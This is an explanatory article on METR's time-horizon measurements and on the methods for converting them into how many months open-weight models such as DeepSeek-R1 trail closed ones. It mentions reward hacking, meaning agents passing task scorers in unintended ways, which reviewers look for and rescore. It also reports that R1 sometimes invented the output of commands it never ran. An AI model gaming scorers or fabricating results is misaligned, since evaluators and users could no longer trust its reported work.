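# Measuring how far open-weight AI models lag closed ones by the length of tasks they complete

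## What are open-weight models, and what does a time horizon measure?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and they are enough to run the model even if the developer doesn't publish its data or code. Prominent open-weight families include DeepSeek (from the Chinese company of the same name), Qwen (Alibaba), Kimi (Moonshot AI), GLM (Zhipu AI) and gpt-oss (OpenAI, released in August 2025). Outsiders can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, only through its developer's service or the developer's partners. The closed frontier is the best result that any publicly released closed model has reached by a given date.

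The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching the same level. If a closed model reached it in January and an open-weight model in September, the lag at that level is eight months. The measured lag depends on how performance is measured. Many comparisons use a static benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a model answers in one response each, with each answer marked right or wrong. A common one is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Other comparisons use a composite index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research institute Epoch AI.

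An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a fixed success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. The software around the model, called its scaffold, gives it tools, runs the commands it writes, returns the output and prompts it for the next step. Elicitation means choosing the scaffold, prompts and budget so that a model shows what it can do. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the time horizon in March 2025 and has made most of the measurements since.

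### Why people want the gap in months

The developer of a closed model decides who may use it, can watch for misuse, and can tighten safeguards or cut off access after release. Publishing the weights ends that control, because whoever downloads a copy can run it on their own hardware and retrain it to drop its refusals, and the developer cannot recall it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced time horizons, lists autonomous weapons development and self-replication outside human control among the things that sufficiently capable systems could do. People worried about such a capability need to know how long after it first appears in a closed model anyone will be able to download it. That delay is the time defenders have to patch software and legislators have to write rules. A company deciding whether to pay for a closed model or wait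 for a free one also needs to know the delay, which a lead of eight percentage points on an exam does not measure.

### Tasks, people and agents

METR starts from a collection of tasks that span a very wide range of difficulty. In the 2025 paper these came from three places. HCAST, a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, supplied 97, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research-engineering problems in machine learning, each rated at eight hours. Early models could do almost none of this, so METR's researchers wrote 66 very short items, the Software Atomic Actions, which take a person between one and 30 seconds. Some examples from the paper show what the range looks like:

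| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from a list of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular-dynamics simulation |
| 56 minutes | Work out from examples how one data format maps to another, and write a script that converts it |
| 8 hours | Write custom graphics-card code that makes a trading backtester about 30 times faster |

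A program scores every task. When the raw score is a number rather than a pass or fail, METR sets a threshold representing human performance. For HCAST tasks, the threshold is the target the human testers were also trying to reach. For RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. METR calls the original task collection TH1.0 and the revised one of January 2026 TH1.1. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical re-analysis of METR's public data, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) count 228 tasks in TH1.1, in 79 families of related tasks.

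METR measures the length of a task by timing people who complete it. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. It gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. If two people need one hour and four hours, the task length is two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. The geometric mean suits a scale that measures growth in doublings, and it keeps one very slow worker from dominating the result.

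Counting only successful attempts may make some of the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, because a person who would have needed two days but gave up after one is left out of the task's measured length. Of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the 2025 paper, 286 succeeded. Missing context makes tasks look longer, since METR's contractors start out knowing nothing about the project. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on real fixes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A "two-hour task" is best read as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

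Some task lengths are estimates rather than measured human times. Nguyen and Fithian say that tasks usually have about four human attempts each, and that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the TH1.1 tasks because it had no valid measurement. The estimates are concentrated among the longest tasks. When METR released TH1.1, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

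Then the agents attempt the same tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts its measurements, staff first try the model on a small development set, choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. For an open-weight model, METR must also find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and stably and, because the test tasks are private, keeps no data. The agent then gets six independent runs at each task in a separate test set, each with a limit on time and on tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). The 2025 paper used eight runs per task. Afterwards, reviewers look for reward hacking, which is passing a test's scorer in a way the task's designers did not intend, and rescore runs where they find it. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks per model.

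### The success curve

These runs produce a table of successes and failures, along with the time a human takes to complete each task. Before any fitting, METR reduces the influence of large task families, because sixteen variants of one puzzle provide less evidence than sixteen unrelated tasks. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Each of the sixteen variants therefore has a weight of 1/4, for a total of 4, while a task with no variants has a weight of 1.

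METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. With t for the task's human time, p for the probability of success and exp for the exponential function, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h50 − log2 t)))

For each agent, METR fits two numbers, h50 and b, so that the curve matches the recorded successes and failures as closely as possible. When t equals h50, the bracket is zero, exp(0) is 1, and p is one half. So h50 is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. Because the logarithm is base 2, each step along the scale doubles the task length. The other number, b, is the steepness of the curve, and every doubling of t multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by exp(−b).

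The 80% time horizon, the length at which the agent should succeed four times in five, follows from the same curve. Rearranged, the formula gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b(log2 h50 − log2 t)

At p = 0.8 the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the left side is ln 4, about 1.386. Writing h80 for the t that satisfies this and solving for it gives

log2 h80 = log2 h50 − ln 4 / b

Take an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and, for illustration, b = 0.6. Then ln 4 / b is 2.31, so the 80% horizon lies 2.31 doublings below two hours. Two to the power 2.31 is 4.96, and 120 minutes divided by 4.96 is about 24 minutes. The rest of this imaginary agent's curve looks like this:

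| Task length for a skilled person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. An agent with a two-hour horizon still completes nearly a quarter of eight-hour tasks, and it fails about a quarter of half-hour tasks. The chosen b is realistic, because Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b between about 0.54 and 0.69. With the chosen b, the example agent's 99% horizon is about 36 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could badly distort the estimate.

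The steepness of the curve matters when comparing models. An agent with the same two-hour horizon but a flatter curve, say b = 0.4, has an 80% horizon of only 11 minutes. Two models can therefore have the same 50% horizon while their 80% horizons differ by a factor of two. Some of that difference may be noise in the fits, though. Nguyen and Fithian's baseline model, first tried in a METR research note, gives all agents the same b. It predicted held-out data better than METR's model with separate slopes on eleven of twelve measures of accuracy. With a common b, the ratio between two models' horizons is the same at every success rate.

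The formula also assumes that each doubling in human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian relaxed this assumption and found that each doubling adds about the same difficulty over most of the range, but very little between 2 and 30 minutes. They estimate that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

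METR estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap, repeating the calculation on new samples drawn from the existing data. In each round, it draws task families at random with replacement (the same family can come up twice), then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, and refits the curve. The middle 95% of the horizons from 10,000 rounds form the confidence interval.

The intervals can be very wide. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. That model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks were hard enough to show the upper limit of its ability. Adding long tasks narrows the interval. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, the upper bound was 4.4 times the central estimate on TH1.0 and 2.3 times on TH1.1, which has more long tasks.

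However, much of this error is common to all models. If the tasks in a collection are unusually easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too high. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's value. The ratio between an open-weight model's horizon and a closed model's should likewise be more reliable than either horizon alone, as long as both models attempted the same tasks.

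### What a horizon does not mean

MIT Technology Review called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI", a line that The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) repeats with some sympathy. The most common mistake is to think the horizon is how long an agent can work alone. It measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and the agent's own working time does not enter the calculation. On tasks that agents complete, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer builds up by trial and error. An agent with a two-hour horizon may need only half an hour for a task that takes a person two hours.

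A 50% horizon is mostly an average over tasks that the agent can do and tasks that it cannot, not a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. METR illustrates this with GPT-5, using a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user with a particular two-hour task can therefore expect repeated attempts to help in only some cases.

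A task's length must also come from one coherent piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous ones.

The tasks used to measure a time horizon limit what we can infer from it about work in general. They come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions, no colleagues to consult and results that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks against 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of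 equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks.

METR has since tested models on work whose results are harder to check. In tests published in November 2026, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model with an eight-hour horizon is therefore far from being able to do a day's work in every office job.

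A time horizon also depends on the task collection used to measure it. Lee, writing in April 2026, gives GPT-5 a horizon of three hours, while METR's example gives 2 hours 17 minutes. The figures differ because METR had moved to the TH1.1 collection and corrected an error in its curve fitting, not because GPT-5 had improved. When two models' horizons come from different collections, the gap between them mixes such revisions with real differences between the models.

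### Human time and percentage scores

A time horizon has an advantage over a percentage score for comparing models released years apart. As Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains, a benchmark can't distinguish a bad model from a terrible one if both score 0%, or a good model from an excellent one if both score 100%. Models now move quickly through the range in between. Researchers then write a harder test, but its scores have no fixed relation to those on the old one, so the trend can't be continued. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives this as the main reason to take METR's method seriously, though the essay mostly warns against reading too much into it.

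Measuring tasks by how long they would take a person puts tasks from separate tests on one scale, whether they take three seconds or eight hours. The scale has no upper limit in principle, since there is always a longer task. Kwa and colleagues used it to compare GPT-2, a 2019 model with a horizon of two seconds, and o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025 with a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizons differ by a factor of 3,300, or nearly twelve doublings, and no single exam could have measured both models. In practice, the scale extends only as far as the available tasks, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on TH1.1 are unreliable.

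The Epoch Capabilities Index is also not limited by the ceiling of any single test, because it estimates the difficulty of many benchmarks and the ability of many models together. The drawback, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, is that its scores aren't tied to anything outside the statistical model. A gap of ten index points doesn't correspond to anything a person can picture, whereas most programmers have a feel for the difference between a half-hour job and a four-hour one.

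### How fast the horizon grows

The doubling time is how long it takes the closed frontier's time horizon to double. To estimate it, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which on this plot means exponential growth. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, the fitted doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

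That seven-month figure is still widely quoted but is now out of date. The 2025 paper already contained signs of faster growth, with a doubling time of 143 days for models from 2024 alone and o3 clearly above the long-run trend line. TH1.1 then showed faster growth among models from 2024 onward, although METR cautioned that it could not compare the two collections over the whole period because it had not re-tested the models from before 2023. By late 2026, press accounts were attributing a four-month doubling time to "the original" chart, which conflates the later measurements with the 2025 paper's own result.

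Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the current figure on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which presents METR's next round of measurements, with much longer and more open-ended tasks (TH2). Faisal (2026) relays The Information's account of these measurements in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. According to that account, the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

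The 3.6-month doubling time is a second-hand figure, but a rough calculation supports it. The time horizon rose from 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. That is 4.4 doublings in under 17 months, or one about every 3.7 months. The two horizons come from different task collections, so the close match is partly luck.

Doubling times depend on the human task times used to calculate them as much as on the models. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults from public software projects, horizons doubled about every 70 days, twice as fast as on METR's own tasks with 2024 models. They suspect the cause is the benchmark's time labels, which estimate how long an engineer already familiar with the code would need and may be too short, particularly for easy tasks. If the labels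 for easy tasks are too short, older, weaker models get horizons that are too low, and progress from them to newer models looks faster than it was.

If the horizon doubles every seven months, as in the 2025 paper, it grows by a factor of about 3.3 in a year, compared with a factor of ten at the current pace of a doubling every 3.6 months. An open-weight model with a tenth of the closed frontier's horizon would be about a year behind at the current pace and nearly two years behind at the 2025 paper's pace.

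## How is a time horizon turned into a lag in months?

The lags of one and two years just mentioned come from converting the tenfold difference into 3.3 doublings and multiplying by the doubling time. Researchers can also count the days between two releases or measure the distance between two trend lines. These methods can give lags that differ by a factor of two for the same model, even when they use the same horizon for it.

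### Three conversion rules

The matched-model lag needs only release dates and a ranking. Find the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open-weight one on the same tasks, and count the days between their releases. With T for a release date and H for a horizon, the lag L is

L = T_open − min{T_i : H_i ≥ H_open}

where i runs over the closed models and "min" picks the earliest date. The rule makes no assumption about how fast horizons grow. It also ignores the size of the gap, so it gives the same answer if every task turns out to be twice as long as METR thought. It has no answer when the open-weight model beats every closed one. It can mislead when closed models are few, because the frontier moves in jumps. If one closed model scores 20 minutes and the next scores 60, an open-weight model at 25 minutes gets matched with the 60-minute model, which may have come out many months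 after the 20-minute one.

The doublings rule uses the size of the gap. With D for the doubling time of the closed frontier,

L = D × log2(H_closed / H_open)

An open-weight model with half the frontier's horizon is one doubling time behind, and a model with a quarter of it is two behind. This rule needs only two horizons and a growth rate, so it is useful when METR has tested few models. But it assumes that the frontier grew at a steady pace between the two levels. It also needs a specific number for each horizon, and METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, is "at least 16 hours", so the rule can give only a minimum lag behind that model.

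A trend lag comes from fitting one straight line to the closed models and another to the open-weight models, on a plot of log2 H against release date:

closed: log2 H = a_c + t / D_c

open: log2 H = a_o + t / D_o

Here t is the date, a_c and a_o are the heights of the lines at the starting date, and D_c and D_o are the two doubling times. The lag at a horizon h is the horizontal distance between the lines at that height:

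L(h) = (D_o − D_c) log2 h + D_c a_c − D_o a_o

If the two groups double at the same rate, the first term is zero and the lag is the same at every level. If closed models double every four months and open-weight models every six, the lag grows by two months each time h doubles, so a single trend lag means little without the level or date it was read at. Fitting lines averages out chance variation between individual models. But one open-weight model isn't enough to define a line, and with two or three the slope is mostly noise. The open-weight line is a forecast rather than a measurement above the longest horizon that any open-weight model has reached.

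### DeepSeek-R1 under each rule

DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, on 20 January 2025. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* put R1's horizon at slightly over 35 minutes on a set of 76 tasks. R1 did slightly better than OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, and much worse than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), released on 22 October 2024. (METR adds "New" to distinguish it from a June model with the same name.) Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) is therefore the first closed model at or above R1's level, and the matched-model lag is the 90 days between their releases. METR found the same ranking of models at an 80% success rate, so the lag is the same there.

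The doublings rule requires horizons for R1 and the leading closed model measured on the same task collection. An unofficial copy of METR's data on an aggregator site lists horizons of 26.9 minutes for R1, 29.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and 39.2 for o1. OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024, was the leading closed model when R1 came out. The copy labels these figures TH1.1, but that is probably wrong, because METR (2026) included no open-weight model in its March 2026 list of models fitted on TH1.1. The Claude figure also matches METR's TH1.0 value of 30 minutes, not its TH1.1 value of 20. The calculations below therefore treat all three figures as TH1.0 values, with R1's the least certain.

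Mixing horizons from different versions of the estimates can change the lag substantially. Comparing R1's 26.9 minutes, which comes from another version, with the closed models' horizons in TH1.1 would put Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) below R1, at 20 minutes. The first closed model to match R1 would then be o1, at 38 minutes, and the lag would fall from 90 days to 46.

On the copy's numbers, o1's horizon is 1.46 times R1's, a gap of 0.54 doublings. Multiplying that gap by 131 days, METR's doubling time on TH1.1 for models since 2023, gives a lag of 71 days. Using METR's doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019 gives 106 days. The most consistent choice is METR's TH1.0 estimate of 165 days for models since 2023, because it comes from the same collection as the horizons. It gives a lag of 90 days, which agrees with the matched-model lag only by coincidence.

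All of these figures leave out the 46 days between o1's release and R1's, because the doublings rule only estimates how long before o1's release the closed frontier passed R1's level. At 131 days per doubling, the frontier passed that level, 26.9 minutes, around 25 September 2024, which is 71 days before o1's release and 117 days before R1's. The corrected lag is 136 days with a 165-day doubling time and 152 days with a 196-day one.

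The trend lag for R1 alone is the time between the date the closed models' trend line reaches R1's time horizon and R1's release. Thirteen closed models set a new record on TH1.0 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. On a trend line fitted to all thirteen, the time horizon doubles every 165 days, in agreement with METR's own fit, and reaches R1's 26.9 minutes in mid-August 2024, which gives a lag of about 155 days. But six of those models came out after R1. A line fitted to the seven released before R1 is less steep and reaches R1's time horizon in late October 2024, which gives a lag of about 85 days.

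| Rule | Point of comparison | R1's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), 22 October 2024 | 90 days |
| Nearest model below R1 | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | 130 days |
| Doublings, at 131 days each | o1 | 71 days |
| Doublings, at 165 days each | o1 | 90 days |
| Doublings, at 196 days each | o1 | 106 days |
| Doublings at 165 days, plus o1's age | o1, 5 December 2024 | 136 days |
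| Closed trend line, models to January 2025 | late October 2024 | about 85 days |
| Closed trend line, models to November 2025 | mid-August 2024 | about 155 days |

The o1-preview row matches METR's report, which placed R1 roughly at the level of "frontier models in September of 2024", a little over four months before R1's release. METR was identifying the closest model, while the matched-model rule requires one at least as good as R1. Both approaches are reasonable, but stating the lag as a range assumes the least. The best public closed model was slightly below R1 from 12 September and clearly above it from 22 October, so closed developers passed R1's level at some point in those 40 days, and the lag is between 90 and 130 days.

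The same report also says that open-weight models were level with the state of the art "from 7 months ago", which would put R1 nearly twice as far behind as the September comparison suggests. The report doesn't explain how the seven months were counted. Counting back from its publication in early March 2025 gives August 2024, and counting back from R1's release gives June, so neither matches the September comparison. The figure may also reflect R1's weaker results on METR's machine-learning research problems.

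### How measurement error carries over

Because the doublings rule takes the logarithm of a ratio, a given percentage error in either horizon shifts the lag by the same number of days, however large the gap is. If R1's true horizon were half the measured one, log2(H_closed / H_open) would go up by one, and the lag would grow by one doubling time. At 131 days per doubling, overestimating one horizon by 20% moves the lag by 34 days, and overestimating it by 50% moves the lag by 77 days.

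METR says its 95% intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions. An interval that wide around R1's 26.9 minutes would run from about 13 to 54 minutes. If R1's horizon were 13 minutes, the first closed model to match it would be the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June 2024 with 19 minutes on TH1.0, and the lag would be 214 days. If it were 54 minutes, the first would be Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025 with 56 minutes, and R1 would be 35 days ahead. The horizon data therefore can't rule out either a seven-month lag or a small lead.

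That range is too pessimistic, because it lets R1's horizon move while every closed model stays put, whereas models tested on the same tasks share much of their error. If σ_c and σ_o are the errors of the two horizons in doublings, and ρ is the correlation between them, the error of the gap is

σ_gap = √(σ_c² + σ_o² − 2ρσ_cσ_o)

If each horizon is uncertain by one doubling either way and the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), the gap between the horizons is uncertain by 1.4 doublings, or 185 days at 131 days per doubling. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, a value chosen only for illustration, the uncertainty shrinks to 0.63 doublings, or 83 days, which is still about as large as R1's lag.

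METR runs its bootstrap separately for each model, so its published intervals don't show the correlation between two models' horizon estimates. To get an interval for a lag, an analyst has to go back to the individual runs and, in each bootstrap round, draw the same random set of tasks for both models and record the ratio of their horizons. Subtracting one model's published upper limit from another's lower limit exaggerates the error.

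Some errors don't cancel even then. Until March 2026, METR's curve fitting contained a penalty that made all the success curves too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models and tended to lower those of weak ones. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut to the frontier model's horizon is 0.32 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that would have shortened the measured lag by six weeks for an open-weight model whose own horizon didn't change.

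The doubling time is also an estimate, with METR giving a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for TH1.1 models since 2023. Across that interval, R1's estimated lag of 71 days ranges from 58 to 87 days. For a gap this small, the uncertainty in the doubling time matters much less than the errors in the horizons. For a model three doublings behind, however, the lag ranges from 321 to 483 days, a difference of more than five months.

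### Which dates and which models

A model's release date can mean the day its weights became available for download or the day outsiders could first use it through the developer's service. These dates differ when a developer offers a model as a paid service before publishing its weights. The date of first access matters to a company choosing a supplier, but the security questions in the previous section depend on the download date, because the developer keeps control of the model until then. Counting from the date a result appears on METR's chart would add METR's own delays to the lag. METR added R1 on 6 March 2025, 45 days after its release, and DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, only in June 2025.

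The lag also depends on whether it is measured on a model's release day or later. R1 came out 90 days after the first closed model to reach its level, and the lag then grew by one day each day, reaching 217 days on 27 May 2025. On 28 May DeepSeek released an updated version, R1-0528, which METR measured at 32 minutes on TH1.0. The first closed model at that level was o1, so the lag dropped to 174 days and began to climb again. Counting only release days captures the lag at its low points, and so gives the most flattering view of open-weight models. The lag on a random day will usually be larger.

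The lag also depends on which open-weight model is chosen. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B came out in September 2024 with a horizon of about five minutes on TH1.0, roughly the same as GPT-4's in March 2023, so its lag was 18 months. R1 came out only four months after Qwen2.5-72B, and its lag was three months. The best open-weight model is the right choice for anyone worried about what can be downloaded, since a single strong model is enough. The average lag across all open-weight models describes how their developers are doing as a group, and it will nearly always be longer than the best model's.

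The closed side has a similar problem, because METR doesn't test every model. It warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models, and its May 2026 page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among recent models without a horizon. If METR skips the closed model that first reached some level, the matched-model rule uses a later one, and the measured lag is too short. Skipping the best open-weight model makes the measured lag too long, and this error may well be more common, because METR has tested far fewer open-weight models than closed ones.

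### Closed models that nobody outside can use

All the lags above compare open models with public closed ones. Developers finish models before releasing them, and never release some, so the best closed model is usually ahead of the best closed model available to the public. METR publishes a model's horizon only once the model is public, so its chart omits this part of the gap.

METR's unusual access to Anthropic's internal data gives some idea of the delay between the end of a model's training and its public release. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked with data on training and computing power, interviews, and results for unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they examined three recent internal models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in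 August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. All three were still unreleased when METR published its assessment on 5 November, so the delay for Model 2 is more than three months.

If an open-weight model eventually matches Model 2, its lag will be at least three months longer when counted from the end of Model 2's training than from its release. The earlier date is the relevant one for a capability that the closed developer's own staff could misuse or that thieves could steal, but it makes no difference to ordinary users. Open-weight developers also have finished models waiting for release, so a comparison that uses internal dates for one side should use them for the other, though these dates are rarely public. If both sides hold models back for three months, the lag is the same whether it is measured from internal dates or release dates.

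The assessment can't supply an internal lag in time horizons because it relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

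Unreleased models also affect the growth rate. The technical documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7 times, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that with public models alone one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks the internal results rule this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) If time horizons behave like the index, a doubling time fitted to public models is too long for the internal frontier. The doublings rule then needs a shorter D, which reduces the lag, as well as a higher H_closed, which increases it.

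### Why the lag can shrink while the gap stays the same

The doubling time affects the lag even when open-weight models make no relative progress. Suppose the best open-weight model always has a quarter of the closed frontier's horizon, a constant gap of two doublings. The middle column of the table shows its lag at three of METR's growth rates. The right-hand column shows how many times longer the frontier's horizon is than the open-weight model's if the lag stays at six months instead.

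| Frontier's doubling time | Lag at a constant gap of two doublings | Ratio of horizons at a constant six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 1.8 |
| 4.3 months | 8.6 months | 2.6 |
| 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 3.2 |

The lag in months may halve only because closed models are improving twice as fast, while open-weight models keep pace and the ratio of the two groups' time horizons stays the same. If the lag stays at six months while progress in closed models speeds up, the difference in what the two groups can do is growing. Reports should therefore give the ratio of horizons as well as the lag when the frontier is speeding up.

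Acceleration also means that the latest doubling time understates the lag. If the closed frontier's last doubling took 3.6 months and the one before it took five, a model two doublings behind is 8.6 months late, but doubling the current 3.6 gives only 7.2. The doubling time should come from the period in which the closed frontier crossed the gap. How long open-weight models will need to reach today's frontier depends instead on their own doubling time. If that is six months, two doublings will take them a year, even if closed models made the same progress in seven months.

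## What did METR find when it tested open-weight models?

METR measured open-weight models directly during 2025. DeepSeek's models trailed the closed frontier by about three to six months on METR's general tasks, and by longer on AI research tasks. The series has no direct measurements of open-weight models from 2026. The update log in an August 2026 copy of METR's time-horizon page runs to 8 May 2026, but its last open-weight entry is Kimi K2 Thinking on 19 November 2025. METR added eight closed models after that date. The results therefore can't show how far behind open-weight models are now.

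METR wrote reports on three of the evaluations. Its *Evaluation reports* lists 13 reports, ten of them marked as partnerships with a developer, all on closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models and are labelled "No company involvement". The difference affects timing. METR published its reports on o1-preview, o3 and GPT-5 on the day each model was released, but its reports on DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 came out 48 and 44 days after release. The list has no report on gpt-oss-120b or Kimi K2 Thinking, although METR added both to its chart.

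### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published the weights of V3 on 26 December 2024. Unlike R1, V3 does not write out long reasoning before it answers. In its report of 12 February 2025, METR estimated V3's horizon at about 30 minutes, on par with Anthropic's original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June 2024. The two releases were 189 days apart, which gives a matched-model lag of just over six months.

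That lag depends on treating the two models as tied. If V3 was slightly better than the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first closed model at its level would be o1-preview, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024, and the lag would fall to 105 days.

Three weeks later, METR published a second figure for V3, slightly under 33 minutes, as a comparison for R1. The figure rose because METR used a different selection of tasks, not because V3 had improved. The rise from 30 to 33 minutes is small, equal to about three weeks of frontier progress at TH1.0's 165-day doubling time.

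### DeepSeek-R1 on general tasks

R1 was the more interesting test because DeepSeek had built it from the same base model as V3 and trained it to reason before answering. When OpenAI took a similar step from GPT-4o to o1-preview, its models' horizon rose sharply.

METR tested R1 on 76 tasks: 69 from the V3 evaluation and the seven RE-Bench research problems. The tasks took people between five minutes and eight hours, and few took more than four hours. Most concerned cyberattacks, AI research, software engineering, or the skills a model would need to copy itself to new machines and keep running. METR made every task easier than the dangerous activity it represented, so a model that failed them was probably not dangerous, but a model could pass them without being dangerous. METR had no one with the right expertise to time on 18 tasks, so it studied those tasks and estimated how long a person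 would need.

The scaffold was a version of Triframe, which makes a model consider several actions before taking one. At each step, R1 wrote a plan, then three commands that followed the plan and three that ignored it. R1 rated each of the six commands twice on a scale from −2 to 2, and Triframe ran the one with the highest average rating.

R1 didn't support function calling, the fixed format in which most agents request a tool, so METR prompted it to write its commands as marked blocks of code. If R1 wrote several blocks, Triframe ran the first and discarded the rest. R1's reasoning was also very long, so METR removed earlier reasoning from the history provided at each step. These changes improved R1's results on a separate development set.

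An outside company hosted the model, and METR had no contact with DeepSeek. Each run could use up to 8 million tokens and 10 hours, and METR ran almost every model at least five times on each task. It dropped about 3% of runs because the host's service was unstable and those runs timed out.

R1's horizon was slightly over 35 minutes, about two minutes longer than V3's. That difference is 0.085 doublings, or two weeks of frontier progress at 165 days per doubling, and DeepSeek's R1 came out 25 days after V3. METR's intervals are usually too wide for a difference this small to show that R1 was better than V3. None of the models in the comparison, open or closed, had an 80% horizon above 20 minutes.

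METR called the result surprising and described several faults that could explain it. R1 sometimes invented the output of a command it had never run. It returned no command, or several at once, when told to return exactly one. When its code failed, it kept trying to repair it, though METR thought starting again would have worked better. METR speculated that basic extra training for agent work could raise R1's performance significantly. If so, part of the measured lag existed because DeepSeek had not yet done this training, which anyone with the weights could attempt.

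R1's matched-model lag is 90 days, counted from the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). METR's own figure of seven months for open-weight models may come from a comparison carried over from an earlier report, in which METR found V3 level with the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model was released on 20 June 2024, exactly seven months before R1.

According to METR's report, open-weight models cost 5 to 28 times less than closed models of the same ability, depending on the hosting company.

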